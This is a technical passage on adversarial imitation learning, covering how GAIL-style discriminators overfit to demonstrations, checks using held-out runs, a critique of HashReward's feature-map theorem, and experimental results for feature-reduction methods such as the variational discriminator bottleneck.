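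A negative correlation does not prove that the discriminator has memorised its training data, because a discriminator that grows stricter while the policy improves could also produce one. The comparison also requires the true reward. Simulated robots and Atari games such as Qbert provide it, but engineers usually turn to imitation because they don't have one.

### Overfitted discriminators in image generation

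Researchers working on image GANs have run held-out tests with far more data, and some concluded that a discriminator can overfit without doing harm. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) introduced BigGAN, a generator trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs. Its discriminator classified over 98% of the training images as real, but only 50–55% of the validation images, whichever regularisation the researchers applied.

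A discriminator that accepts half of the unseen real images is no better than random guessing, as the paper claims, only if it also accepts about half of the generated ones. This discriminator's training loss approached zero, so it must have rejected nearly all the generated images. It has overfitted badly, but its output still helps to distinguish real images from generated ones.

BigGAN's pictures were much better than those of earlier systems. At 128 by 128 pixels, it reduced the FID, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, from 18.7 to 8.7. The training photographs closest to its pictures were visibly different from them, so the generator was not copying. The researchers concluded that the discriminator's role is to distil the training data into a useful signal, not to generalise. Making the discriminator smaller or adding dropout, which randomly disables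 parts of a network during training, gave worse results.

The same may not hold for imitation, for two reasons. First, a GAN's generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's output at each generated image, so it can improve even when every image has a low score. A policy trained by reinforcement learning normally receives only the score. Second, a million memorised photographs still represent the world's images fairly well, but ten memorised runs are little help in predicting what the expert would do on the next one.

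With smaller collections, overfitting also harms image generators. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained a generator called StyleGAN2 on subsets of 70,000 photographs of faces. Every run started in the same way, but after a while the pictures began to get worse, and this happened sooner with fewer photographs. The decline began when the discriminator's outputs for real and generated images no longer overlapped enough. Its outputs for held-out photographs meanwhile became more and more like those for generated images. Karras and colleagues turned this drift into a ratio:

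r_v = (E[D_train] − E[D_validation]) / (E[D_train] − E[D_generated]).

Here D is the logit, and each average covers 256 images. The ratio is 0 if the discriminator scores held-out images like training images and 1 if it scores them like generated ones. Doubling all the logits changes the plain gap but not the ratio, so the ratio can be compared between networks with different output scales.

With D in place of the logit, the ratio for the invented scores above is 0.03 for the sound discriminator, 0.94 for the memorising one and 0 for the one that relies on the headlamp. For the discriminator that cannot separate anything, it is 0.01/0.01 = 1, which would suggest complete overfitting. But the ratio is mostly noise when its denominator is close to zero, so the three averages should always accompany it.

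Karras and colleagues preferred a measure that needs no validation images, because these use up scarce data. Their measure, r_t, is the average sign of the logit on training images. They used it to control how strongly they distorted images before discrimination, with a target of 0.6. Since each sign is +1 or −1, a value of 0.6 means that 80% of the training images have a positive logit. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, still presents both measures.

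For imitation, r_t is hard to interpret. When the policy is weak, a sound discriminator gives nearly every expert pair a positive logit, so r_t is close to 1 even without overfitting. In the face experiments, the outputs for real and generated images overlapped at first, which made their later separation informative. In imitation, an early policy that drives into walls may never produce that overlap.

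### An accuracy that looked healthy

Engineers often take a discriminator accuracy slightly above 50% during training as a sign that the policy is nearly indistinguishable from the expert. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, report a case where this would have been wrong. They trained GAIL for about five million steps in a simulator of Klask, a table-top game in which each player steers a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. Training was stable. The discriminator's accuracy was 55–60% and its loss was 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a discriminator that always outputs 0.5.

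The resulting policy drifted passively towards the centre. When it played against itself, 20% of games ended with a peg in a goal, which is a fault in Klask, compared with 16% for behavioural cloning. (Sohm and colleagues also cite its ratio of goals scored to goals conceded in these games, 1.14, but any policy that plays itself should have a ratio of about 1.) It did outscore the cloned policy in games between the two, by about 1.4 goals to one. These figures come from a single trained policy for each method, so another training run might give different results.

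To test what the discriminator had learned, they varied only the distance between peg and ball in expert validation data and scored each version again. The logit fell steadily as the distance grew. Staying close to the ball is a sensible feature to reward, and the expert's own reward included it. But the logit varied only between 0.00 and 0.09, so D stayed between 0.50 and 0.52, and GAIL's reward between 0.69 and 0.74 per step. Over a full game of 250 steps, perfect positioning would add at most 11.5 to the roughly 173 that the policy collects regardless of position.

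Sohm and colleagues do not claim that this weak signal caused the poor play, because there is another possible explanation. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, whereas GAIL's policy could command up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator may therefore have distinguished the policy from the expert by the size of their actions.

The accuracy was misleading, because the same figures imply that a rule rejecting every command above 0.2 metres per second would correctly classify all the expert's pairs and at least 99.65% of the final policy's. The policy's behaviour was therefore almost perfectly distinguishable from the expert's, but the discriminator did not use the difference. One reason may be that, as a safeguard, training froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's data exceeded 75%. A test on held-out expert data would probably have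 shown no gap, since a discriminator that scores everything near 0.5 leaves little room for one. Sweeping the size of the action, as was done for the distance to the ball, would show how much the discriminator relies on it.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) reached a similar view of accuracy in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained language models on worked solutions. They treat a fall in the discriminator's accuracy towards 50% as meaningful only if the language model also answers more held-out questions correctly. Otherwise they call it "reward–task decoupling", which they saw more often when the discriminator scored every token (a word or part of a word) than when it scored only the last one.

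A poor policy alone does not prove that the learned reward is useless, because the reward may still rank answers well enough to help choose between them. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model trained with token-by-token scores answered 38% correctly, compared with 86% when only the last token counted. When Fanconi and colleagues used those token-by-token scores to choose the best of 16 answers from the weaker model, its success rate rose to 56%.

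### Checks for what held-out runs miss

A cue such as the headlamp is present from the start of a run, before anyone has done anything relevant to the task. Żołna and colleagues use this in their training method by measuring the discriminator's accuracy on the first ten frames of expert and learner episodes. Accuracy above 50% there suggests that the discriminator relies on something irrelevant. The same measurement works as a diagnostic and requires no extra demonstrations. It cannot detect a cue that appears only later in the run, and it could raise a false alarm if the expert acts distinctively from the start.

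Engineers who suspect that the discriminator has overfitted to a particular cue can remove that cue and see whether the policy improves. Żołna and colleagues tested this with irrelevant blocks whose positions their discriminator had memorised. They started the learner's episodes with the blocks in positions taken from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to identify the learner. A version of GAIL that had performed poorly with random positions then did much better. This is stronger evidence than a gap in scores, because it shows that the memorised feature was harming the policy.

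Another check is to freeze the policy and train a new discriminator against it. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes such a test on a simulated humanoid that had learned to walk from 74 motion clips. With the policy paused, the retrained discriminator very quickly learned to separate the policy's motion from the clips almost perfectly. The walk may still have differed visibly from the expert's, or the discriminator may have memorised the clips. To tell which, an engineer can train the new discriminator on some expert runs, then test it on other expert runs and fresh runs from the policy. If it still separates them, the difference is real, though it may be a detail that doesn't matter to the task.

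A new discriminator can also reveal a policy that scores well only against the discriminator it trained with, like that of the cart that parks on the centre line. *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) found the same problem in image generation. When the original discriminator was small, the generator could reduce its loss to zero without reducing the distance measured by an independent discriminator. The discriminators mostly showed small gaps between training and test data, so a held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

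The table shows how each check responds to three faults from the corridor.

| Check | Memorised positions | Headlamp | Parked cart | Extra data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out expert runs | Detects | Misses | Misses | Expert runs |
| Accuracy on early frames | Detects if visible at the start | Detects | Misses | None |
| New discriminator, tested on held-out runs | Shows that it memorises too | Finds a difference, not its relevance | Detects | Expert and policy runs |
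| Comparison with true reward | Shows harm, not the cause | Shows harm, not the cause | Detects | True reward |

### What it costs to hold out demonstrations

Tucker and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used trained policies as experts, so they could generate more runs with almost no effort. With a human expert, each held-out run leaves one fewer for training. In the earlier example of a corridor with five possible conditions, an average of 10% of future runs have conditions that don't appear in the ten recordings. If the engineer sets two recordings aside, 12.5% have conditions that don't appear in the remaining eight.

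A test on two held-out runs is also imprecise. If the discriminator's scores are as strongly correlated from step to step as the cart's offset was, two runs of 1,000 steps are equivalent to about 11 independent readings, and the margin of error on the held-out average is roughly 0.4. The test would then detect the memorising discriminator in the table, whose gap is 0.82, but not one with a gap of 0.2. Two runs also give only two observations of anything that stays the same throughout a run, such as which side the expert chooses.

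Cross-validation makes better use of the data because every run serves as test data once. The engineer divides ten runs into five pairs, trains five times with a different pair left out, and averages the five gaps. This could reduce the margin to about 0.2. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used 80% of the data for training and 20% for validation to choose the discount factor for a learned reward. On four tasks, the resulting policies were nearly as good as those from the best possible discount factor, and overfitting was worst when expert data were scarcest.

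For adversarial imitation, cross-validation requires training five policies as well as five discriminators. It also evaluates the training procedure rather than the final reward. The engineer would probably train that reward on all ten runs, leaving none to test it on.

Held-out runs can also help to decide which version of a discriminator to keep. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) reuses a reward model from an earlier iteration because the final one may have overfitted. Choosing the iteration with the smallest held-out gap would be more systematic, but that gap would tend to underestimate the true one, and an unbiased estimate would require another run not used in the choice. With three demonstrations, only one would then be left for training.

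## Why would reducing the features before discrimination help?

An engineer who cannot record more demonstrations can instead shrink the discriminator's input. A network could recognise ten recorded runs by many accidental details in 28,224 pixel values, but a 64-bit code can hold far fewer of them. Cai, Ding and colleagues (2021) formalised this intuition in a theorem about the neural distance in *Imitation Learning from Pixel-Level Demonstrations by HashReward*. HashReward is a variant of GAIL that converts each image into a short binary code before discrimination.

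### The theorem

A feature map φ replaces a run τ with a simpler description φ(τ), for instance by swapping each image for a code. Let D be a class of discriminators that read the original runs, and D′ a class of similar networks that read φ(τ). Let μ be the expert's distribution over whole runs, μ̂_m the m recorded runs and ν the distribution of the trained learner. The engineer wants the original distance d_D(μ,ν) to be small, but training works on the recordings and through the map. It tries to reduce

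d_D′(μ̂_m,ν) = sup over D in D′ of (E_μ̂[D(φ(τ))] − E_ν[D(φ(τ))]).

The paper's formula for the original distance also contains φ, which must be a mistake, because D takes the original runs as input. Counting each run as one sample avoids the problem that steps within a run depend on each other, although the discriminators in GAIL and HashReward score single state-action pairs.

Suppose D′ is even and its outputs lie between −Δ and Δ. Theorem 1 states that if m ≥ 3‖φ(X)‖_F·R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

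d_D(μ,ν) ≤ Δ₁ + Δ₂ + (24‖φ(X)‖_F·R/m)·(1 + log(m/(3‖φ(X)‖_F·R))) + 6Δ√(log(2/δ)/(2m)) + η.

Here ‖φ(X)‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared numbers in the m mapped runs, and R is the spectral complexity of D′. (This version of R includes a factor √(log(2M²)), where M is the width of the widest layer.)

| Term | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Δ₁ | How much the distance between expert and learner changes when D′ and φ replace D |
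| Δ₂ | How far the trained discriminator falls short of the best one in D′ |
| Complexity term, with ‖φ(X)‖_F·R/m | How well D′ can fit accidents of the m recordings |
| Confidence term, with Δ | The allowance for an unlucky set of recordings |
| η | The gap that the trained discriminator still shows after training |

### The proof

Write d̂ for the gap that the trained discriminator actually shows between the recordings and the learner. Adding and subtracting the intermediate distances gives

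d_D(μ,ν) = [d_D(μ,ν) − d_D′(μ,ν)] + [d_D′(μ,ν) − d_D′(μ̂_m,ν)] + [d_D′(μ̂_m,ν) − d̂] + d̂.

The first bracket is at most Δ₁, the third is at most Δ₂, and d̂ is at most η by assumption. To bound the second bracket, we take the discriminator in D′ that best separates the expert from the learner. Its gap on the recordings is at most d_D′(μ̂_m,ν), which is the largest gap any discriminator in D′ achieves there. Subtracting the two gaps cancels the learner's average and leaves the difference between this discriminator's average over all the expert's behaviour and its average over the recordings. That difference is at most the largest sampling error of any discriminator in D′.

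Zhang and colleagues had already bounded this error with McDiarmid's inequality and the spectral complexity. Both sampling terms are twice as large in their bound, because they compare the learner with the best available policy and so count the sampling error twice. Cai and colleagues count it once, but their bound includes the whole measured gap η, which stays large if no available policy can match the recordings.

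### The discrimination-rewarding trade-off

Cai and colleagues use the theorem to explain what they call the discrimination-rewarding trade-off. A discriminator has to be strong enough to give low rewards to runs that differ clearly from the expert's, which one that outputs 0.5 everywhere fails to do. But if it is so strong that it also gives low rewards to runs nearly as good as the expert's, like the discriminator that memorised positions in the corridor, the policy has no higher rewards to guide its improvement.

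A map that compresses the image more should shrink the bound's complexity term but raise Δ₁, so the best map lies somewhere between the raw image and a constant. Cai and colleagues add that the discriminator's labels should help train the map, because a compressor trained only to reconstruct images may discard the features that distinguish the expert from the learner.

Training curves from the Atari game Qbert show both failures. (The paper prints the reward as −log D, which fits the reverse convention; the equivalent here is −ln(1−D).) With plain GAIL, and with GAIL on the output of an autoencoder, the imitation reward did not rise when the true reward did. With a binary code trained without labels, the learner's imitation reward stayed almost equal to the expert's throughout training, so it could not guide the policy.

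The curves are consistent with this account but don't establish it. If the discriminator improves along with the policy, the average reward can stay flat even while the discriminator still ranks the policy's actions usefully within each round, and GAIL did reach about three-quarters of the expert's score on Qbert. Showing that the discriminator had memorised the demonstrations, rather than found real differences, would require testing it on held-out expert runs.

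### What the bound gives for 20 runs

Cai and colleagues collected 20 expert runs per task. With δ = 0.05 the confidence term is

6Δ√(log(40)/40) = 1.82Δ.

The distance can never exceed 2Δ, and the confidence term alone is 91% of that maximum. No feature map can reduce this term, because φ does not appear in it. Reducing it to 0.1Δ would take about 6,600 runs. As with the GAIL bound, part of the term is slack, and using the average Rademacher complexity lowers it to 0.55Δ.

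φ is supposed to improve the complexity term. This term depends on the Euclidean norm of the input and hardly at all on the number of inputs, which enters R directly only through a logarithm. The table compares the two kinds of input for runs of 1,000 states, ignoring the actions. If every run's input has Euclidean norm B, then ‖φ(X)‖_F is B√m, and the theorem's condition on m becomes m ≥ 9B²R².

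| Input | Length of one state | Length of a run | Runs needed to meet the condition if R = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84 × 84 × 4 pixels between 0 and 1 | Up to 168 | Up to 5,313 | Up to 254 million |
| 64-bit code of +1s and −1s | 8 | 253 | 576,000 |

The code is 21 times shorter, but this does not by itself show a large gain, because length also depends on scale. A dark image in which every pixel is 0.05 has a length of 8.4 without any compression. An autoencoder's code can have any length, because the encoder can divide its output by ten and the decoder can multiply it by ten again.

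### Dividing every pixel by 21

Suppose φ only divides each pixel by 21. This discards no information and cannot make memorising harder, but it reduces ‖φ(X)‖_F by the same factor as the binary code does. The other terms must make up for this in one of two ways.

If D′ has the same weight limits as D, every output shrinks. The networks in the theorem have no biases, and dividing the input of such a ReLU network by 21 divides its output by 21. The distance through φ is then d/21, where d is the original distance, so Δ₁ is 20d/21. The theorem reads

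d ≤ 20d/21 + (the other terms), or d ≤ 21 × (the other terms),

and the factor of 21 has come back. Because of the logarithm, the complexity term even ends up slightly larger than before.

Alternatively, the first layer's weights can be 21 times as large. D′ can then compute exactly what D could, so Δ₁ is 0. But this raises the first layer's spectral norm by a factor of 21, which raises R and leaves the product ‖φ(X)‖_F·R unchanged.

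A shorter input therefore helps only if the gap between good and bad behaviour does not shrink along with it. Rescaling the inputs also doesn't make the bound useful at 20 runs. For ReLU networks without biases, Δ is the limit on the slope times the length of the longest input. If we measure the weights from zero and some layer is at least 64 wide, R is at least three times the limit on the slope. When all runs have the same length, whatever it is, the complexity term is then at least 72Δ/√20, or about 16Δ, which is eight times the largest possible distance.

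### What the assumptions leave out

Cai and colleagues assume that φ is a bijection, so every run has its own code and no information is lost. A 64-bit code can't do this for every possible input, because it has only about 1.8 × 10^19 values, while four frames of 84 × 84 pixels with 256 grey levels can form 256^28,224 different images. Most of those images never occur in a game, so a code could in principle give each one that does occur a different value, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

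The proof never uses the assumption, so it works for any fixed map, including one that sends every run to the same code. In that case d_D′(μ,ν) is 0, Δ₁ equals d_D(μ,ν), and the theorem only bounds the distance by itself plus some positive terms. All the information that a map loses goes into Δ₁, which the paper does not bound. An engineer cannot measure Δ₁ either, because it depends on the full distributions and the original discriminator class, which the theorem was meant to avoid.

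The requirement that the map be fixed, meaning chosen independently of the recordings, matters more in practice. HashReward trains its code on the same 20 runs that the discriminator uses, pulling the codes of expert states together and pushing them away from those of the learner's states. Suppose a map has memorised the recordings and sends every recorded run to a string of +1s and every other run to a string of −1s. The codes are short and a single neuron can separate them, so both ‖φ(X)‖_F and R can be small, yet the neuron rejects every new expert run. The theorem does not exclude this case because it covers only fixed maps, so it does not cover HashReward, the method it motivated.

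We can fix the argument by treating the map φ and the discriminator as one large network. The relevant class then contains every combination of the two that training could have produced, its complexity includes the weights of φ, and its input is the raw image. This removes most of the apparent gain from a short code. Alternatively, we can choose φ without using the demonstrations, as Tucker and colleagues did when they trained an autoencoder on frames from random play.

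### A lamp, a speedometer and a thousand doors

Three small cases show what Δ₁ does and does not distinguish. In each, the discriminator is a weighted sum of features between 0 and 1, and the absolute weights add up to at most 1. The distance is then the largest gap in any single feature. The feature "centred" is 1 when the cart is within ten centimetres of the centre line, as the expert's cart always is. The value of γ is 0.999 throughout.

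In the first case, the other feature is the headlamp, which was on in every recording and is always off for the policy. The true reward is 1 for each centred step. A policy that is centred 60% of the time has a gap of 0.4 in "centred" and 1 in the lamp, so its distance is 1. A perfect policy has gaps of 0 and 1, so its distance is also 1. The best discriminator uses only the lamp and gives both policies the same reward. If φ drops the lamp, the distances become 0.4 and 0, and the better policy gets the higher reward. Żołna and colleagues point out that such cues may do more harm in control than in image generation, because a generator controls every pixel it outputs, but a policy cannot switch on the lamp.

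In the second case, the other feature is whether the cart is moving, and the true reward is 1 for each step on which it moves. The expert always moves. A cart that parks on the centre line has gaps of 0 and 1, so its distance is 1. If φ drops the movement feature, the distance is 0 and the parked cart counts as a perfect imitation, although it earns none of the 1,000 available reward.

The third case replaces the lamp with 1,000 doors, each of which is open in half of all runs, whoever is driving. With ten recordings, there is an 86% chance that at least one door was open in all of them or closed in all of them. The policy practises without limit and finds that door open half the time, so the measured gap is 0.5. This is larger than the 0.4 gap in centring for a policy that is centred 60% of the time, so the discriminator rewards the state of the door. Dropping the doors prevents this and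 loses no useful information, because their true gap is 0.

| Map | Policy | True distance, all features | True distance after the map | Δ₁ | True loss of reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drops the lamp | Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drops the speed | Parked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Drops the doors | Centred 60% of the time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 400 |

The theorem describes the case of the doors well. Removing them cuts the length of the input from about 22 to at most 1 without shrinking the useful gap, which dividing the pixels by 21 could not do. However, the first two rows have the same distances and the same Δ₁, even though one map fixes the problem and the other hides a complete failure. The theorem cannot distinguish them because its target is the distance over all the features, in which the lamp counts as much as the speed.

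### Putting the true reward in place of the raw distance

The F-variation norm from Zhang and colleagues suggests a better target. Suppose that some function of the features, h(φ(s,a)), is within e of the true reward at every state-action pair, and that h is a constant plus a sum of discriminators in D′ with total weight c. Applying their inequality to the occupancy measures ρ_E and ρ_I of the expert and the learner gives

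V_E − V_I ≤ (2e + c·d_D′(ρ_E,ρ_I))/(1−γ).

The term 2e takes the place of Δ₁ and counts lost information only if the reward depends on it. In the lamp case, the reward is a function of the remaining feature, so e is 0 and c is 1. The bound is 0 for the perfect policy and 400 for the policy centred 60% of the time. These values equal the policies' actual losses. With the lamp included, the same formula gives 1,000 for both. When φ drops the speed, the best prediction from the remaining feature is ½ everywhere, so e is ½ and the bound is 1,000, which is correct for the parked cart.

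An engineer cannot compute e without the true reward, but judging whether a task could depend on speed is easier than guessing the difference between two neural distances.

### Later theory on lost information

An imitator can match an expert's features without matching the expert. *Projected GANs Converge Faster* (2021) proves that when unrestricted discriminators receive only fixed features of the data, the best generator matches the distribution of those features, but not necessarily that of the data. *Latent Policies for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2022) lists the same point among its limitations. By the data-processing inequality, computing a code from the data cannot increase an f-divergence (the family that includes Jensen-Shannon and total variation), so a method that minimises the divergence between codes minimises a lower bound on the divergence between the original data distributions.

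One could use several maps at once. *Stabilizing GAN Training with Multiple Random Projections* (2017) bounds how much two distributions can differ when they match along K random projections, and this bound shrinks as K grows. A few projections can miss large differences, just as the discriminator that scored each box in the corridor separately could not distinguish a policy with two routes from an expert with a million.

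Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, proved an inequality that seems to go in the opposite direction. Their learner summarises its history of camera images and actions in a code z, and the divergence between expert and learner over z is at least as large as the one over the true states. Matching the codes would therefore guarantee matching the states. The two results are compatible because they rely on different relationships between code and state. A code computed from the state can lose information about it, whereas Rafailov and colleagues assume that z retains everything the history reveals about the state, so that the probability of each state given z is the same for expert and learner. The state is then like a noisy copy of z, and by the data-processing inequality the divergence over states cannot exceed the divergence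 over z.

Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information*, extended this to experts whose actions were not recorded. If the true reward depends only on successive states, they show that the loss is at most 2R_max/(1−γ) times the total variation (in the halved version) between the two distributions of successive codes. They also show that the assumption about z is essential, because the probability of a state given z can depend on the policy if the code leaves out what past actions reveal. For example, if the code is a single photograph of the cart, identical photographs can stand for different states, because the cart is moving in the expert's recordings but may be parked in the learner's.

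These theorems identify maps that lose nothing important, but they do not bound the damage from a map that does. Nachum and Yang (2021), in *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation with Contrastive Fourier Features*, give a bound of that kind for behavioural cloning. They learn the map from a separate set of experience, which need not come from an expert, and measure how well a code and an action predict the reward and the next state. Their bound on the loss is the sum of this prediction error, multiplied by factors that include the square of the horizon, and a term for cloning on the codes. With |Z| codes, |A| actions and N independent demonstration pairs, the cloning term is

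(2R_max/(1−γ)²)·√(|Z||A|/N).

Without a map, the number of states would replace |Z|. Merging 10,000 states into 100 codes therefore cuts the demonstrations needed for this term by a factor of 100, but any information lost in the merger counts towards the prediction error. The code does not have to predict the reward if the reward does not depend on the action. This is useful in imitation, where rewards are usually unknown. The constants are again too large for practical use. With eight codes, two actions, γ = 0.999 and rewards between −1 and 1, reducing the term to a tenth of the worst possible loss takes 1.6 billion pairs.

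A code may merge states in which the expert acts differently, provided that it still predicts the next state. If the expert passes a box on the left by day and on the right by night, and both sides are equally safe, a clone that cannot distinguish day from night chooses a side at random and does just as well. Predicting the next code instead of the next state is not enough. Nachum and Yang construct a task with six states and three codes in which the code predicts every reward and every next code perfectly on the data, but a clone trained on the code still performs far worse than the expert.

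Their result does not carry over directly to discriminators. In cloning, the policy acts on the code, so it cannot respond to anything the code omits. An adversarial learner can keep the full image for its policy and compress only the discriminator's input. The policy then still observes the speed but is not rewarded for maintaining it.

### Choosing what to leave out

Showing the discriminator less is still good advice despite these objections, but an engineer can't judge whether a map will help from the theorem's measures, the length of the code and its number of dimensions. A useful map removes details that vary by accident between runs, or that mark the demonstrations for reasons unrelated to the task, and keeps whatever the reward might depend on. For a moving robot, that usually means keeping several successive frames. An engineer should also fix the map before training on the demonstrations,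 or learn it from other data, because otherwise the map itself can memorise the demonstrations.

A general-purpose compressor cannot make this selection. In the block-lifting task of Żołna and colleagues, the discriminator needs the position of the block to be lifted and should ignore the positions of the other two. All three positions are the same kind of information, and training a network to reconstruct the image does not teach it to keep one and drop the others. The selection requires knowledge of the task, and a trained discriminator can supply some of it even when its reward is poor. Sohm and colleagues suggest that probing a discriminator, as they did with the distance to the ball, can help to choose the terms of a hand-written reward. Probing could also help to decide which features to keep.

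If the map has removed too much, it is hard to tell from the discriminator trained on its output, because a held-out test misses the parked cart. A new discriminator trained on all the features would detect the difference in speed, but it would also detect the headlamp, and the engineer would have to decide which difference matters.

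## Which ways of reducing features have worked in experiments?

A discriminator's input should contain whatever the reward depends on and as little else as possible, but the theorems don't show how to find such an input. Researchers have tried many methods, which differ mainly in how they choose what information to remove. They can base this choice on the quality of a reconstructed image, the labels "expert" and "learner", an engineer's knowledge of the task, or data unrelated to the demonstrations.

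### How HashReward builds its code

Cai and colleagues proved their theorem on feature maps for HashReward, which starts by pretraining an autoencoder on images from the demonstrations and from a random policy.

In each round of imitation, the current policy plays and the program draws a batch of state-action pairs from both the expert's data and the learner's. The discriminator receives the code of each image together with the action. The program then updates the encoder, decoder and discriminator together, computes rewards and updates the policy. The loss for the code b(s) of a state s adds up the following terms:

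- The reconstruction term is the squared difference between the image and the decoder's reconstruction of it.
- The near-binary term, with a weight of 0.01, pushes each number in the code towards +1 or −1.
- The pairwise term compares the codes b₁ and b₂ of two states. It is ½‖b₁ − b₂‖² if both states come from the same source, and ½·max(0, 2l − ‖b₁ − b₂‖²) if one is the expert's and the other the learner's, where l is the length of the code.

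Each position where two binary codes differ adds 4 to their squared distance, so the penalty for an expert-learner pair disappears once half the positions differ. Two random codes also differ in half their positions on average.

The pairwise term depends on who produced a state, not on how good the state is. Late in training, a learner's state may be almost identical to an expert's, but the term still pushes their codes apart. It also pulls the codes of the learner's best states towards those of its worst. The reconstruction term works against this, because similar codes are easier to decode into similar images.

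### Scores on 20 tasks

Cai and colleagues tested HashReward on 15 Atari games and five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Trained networks supplied 20 expert runs per task. The researchers trained each method three times with different random seeds, for 10 million steps on Atari and one million on the robots. The robots' policies received a short list of sensor readings, but the discriminators received camera images.

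| Task | Expert | GAIL | HashReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxing | 95.7 | 26.8 | 84.7 |
| Qbert | 4,750 | 3,634 | 4,554 |
| Breakout | 144 | 10.5 | 67.7 |
| Enduro | 470 | 26.5 | 220 |
| Pong | 21 | −18.4 | −5.3 |
| Hopper | 2,305 | 496 | 2,217 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,189 | −1,198 | −79 |
| Humanoid | 1,029 | 360 | 371 |

HashReward beat GAIL on all 15 games and had the best score of any tested method on 12 of them. But it lost at Pong by about five points on average, while the expert won 21–0, and it failed on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. On the robot tasks, the discriminator received only one frame at a time. HalfCheetah's reward depends on speed, which a single frame does not show, so the discriminator may have been unable to detect differences in speed. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hopper's reward also depends partly on speed and HashReward nearly matched the expert there.

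Cai and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the loss removed. The last column shows the number of games on which each version had a higher average score than GAIL.

| Version | Near-binary code | Labels shape the code | Games better than GAIL, out of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder, fixed after pretraining | No | No | 6 |
| Autoencoder, still updated | No | No | 6 |
| Binary autoencoder, fixed after pretraining | Yes | No | 3 |
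| Binary autoencoder, still updated | Yes | No | 5 |
| HashReward without the near-binary term | No | Yes | 10 |
| HashReward | Yes | Yes | 15 |

With three runs per game, some of these wins could be chance, but the pattern is clear. Every version compresses the image with the same network architecture, so compression alone can't explain the difference between three games and 15. The binary codes also have the same Euclidean norm with or without labels, so the theorem's complexity term is the same too. The near-binary term helped only when the labels also shaped the code.

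On Qbert, HashReward's imitation reward rose with the game score, whereas GAIL's had stayed flat. Cai and colleagues also plotted 5,000 expert states and 5,000 learner states, placing states with similar internal representations close together. With GAIL, the points stayed isolated and easy to separate throughout training, while with HashReward the expert's and learner's states formed broad clusters that overlapped more as the policy improved.

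If the plotted expert states came from the training runs, this overlap is indirect evidence against memorising. A code that had memorised those runs would have separated them from the learner's states, however well the learner played. Testing this directly would require new expert runs, which the evaluation did not include.

### Limiting how much information the discriminator gets

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) limits how much information the code carries about the input, without specifying what to remove. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each of the code's 128 numbers, and the discriminator trains on random draws from those normal distributions. If every input gave mean 0 and variance 1, the draws would contain no information about the input.

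The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from this uninformative one. Its average over the expert's and learner's data is an upper limit on the mutual information between input and code, which is how much one reveals about the other. Training tries to keep this average within a budget I_c of 0.5. It adds β times the excess to the discriminator's loss, and after each step it changes β to

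max(0, β + α·(average divergence − I_c)),

where α is a small step size. The penalty thus grows when the code reveals too much and shrinks when there is room to spare. In a comparison on one task, this worked better than any fixed β. Small values gave the same results as GAIL, while large ones sped up early learning but led to worse final policies.

Separating two equally common classes perfectly takes one bit of information, so Peng and colleagues argue that a budget below 1 prevents this. But software usually measures the divergence in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats, so a budget of 0.8 might be too high to prevent it. With a budget of 0.5 nats, Fano's inequality, which relates information to error rates, limits accuracy on the noisy codes to about 95%.

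This limit does not rule out memorising, because whether a state is in the recordings is at most one bit of information. An encoder could give one of its 128 numbers a mean of +1 for recorded expert states and −1 for all others, always with variance 1, and leave the other 127 uninformative. The divergence would then be exactly 0.5 for every input. The method computes rewards from the mean code, without noise, so the best discriminator for these codes would output 0.88 on the recordings and 0.12 everywhere else. GAIL's reward would be 2.13 per step on a recorded run and 0.13 on any new run, good or bad. This contrast is milder than the corridor's memorising discriminator gave (4.61 and 0.01), but the reward still doesn't favour good new behaviour over bad.

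Experiments can test whether training finds such a code. Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to copy movements, each from a single motion-capture clip equivalent to about 100 samples. The table gives the humanoid's average joint-angle error in radians.

| Movement | GAIL | Bottleneck | Bottleneck and gradient penalty | Hand-written reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
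| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Adding noise without limiting information helped less on most movements. According to Peng and colleagues, the network can learn a representation in which such noise makes no difference. They also trained policies from a video of a simulated runner, and only the policy trained with the bottleneck learned to run.

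These results show that the reward became easier to learn from, but not that it generalised. The error measures how far the policy is from the clip it trained on, so an exact copy of the recording would have zero error.

Their maze experiment is more informative about generalisation. They combined the bottleneck with AIRL, the GAIL variant whose reward is the logit, in a form designed to learn a reusable reward. They then froze the reward and used it to train a new policy in a mirror image of the original maze. In the harder maze, the expert's return was 153. The new policies averaged −0.2 with plain AIRL, 74 with the bottleneck, and 157 with the bottleneck and a gradient penalty. With a noisy encoder but no limit on information, they averaged 62, and returns varied so much between runs that the difference from 74 could be chance. In the easier maze, where the expert's return was −5.1, the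 limit had a clearer effect, raising the return from −25.5 to −10.0.

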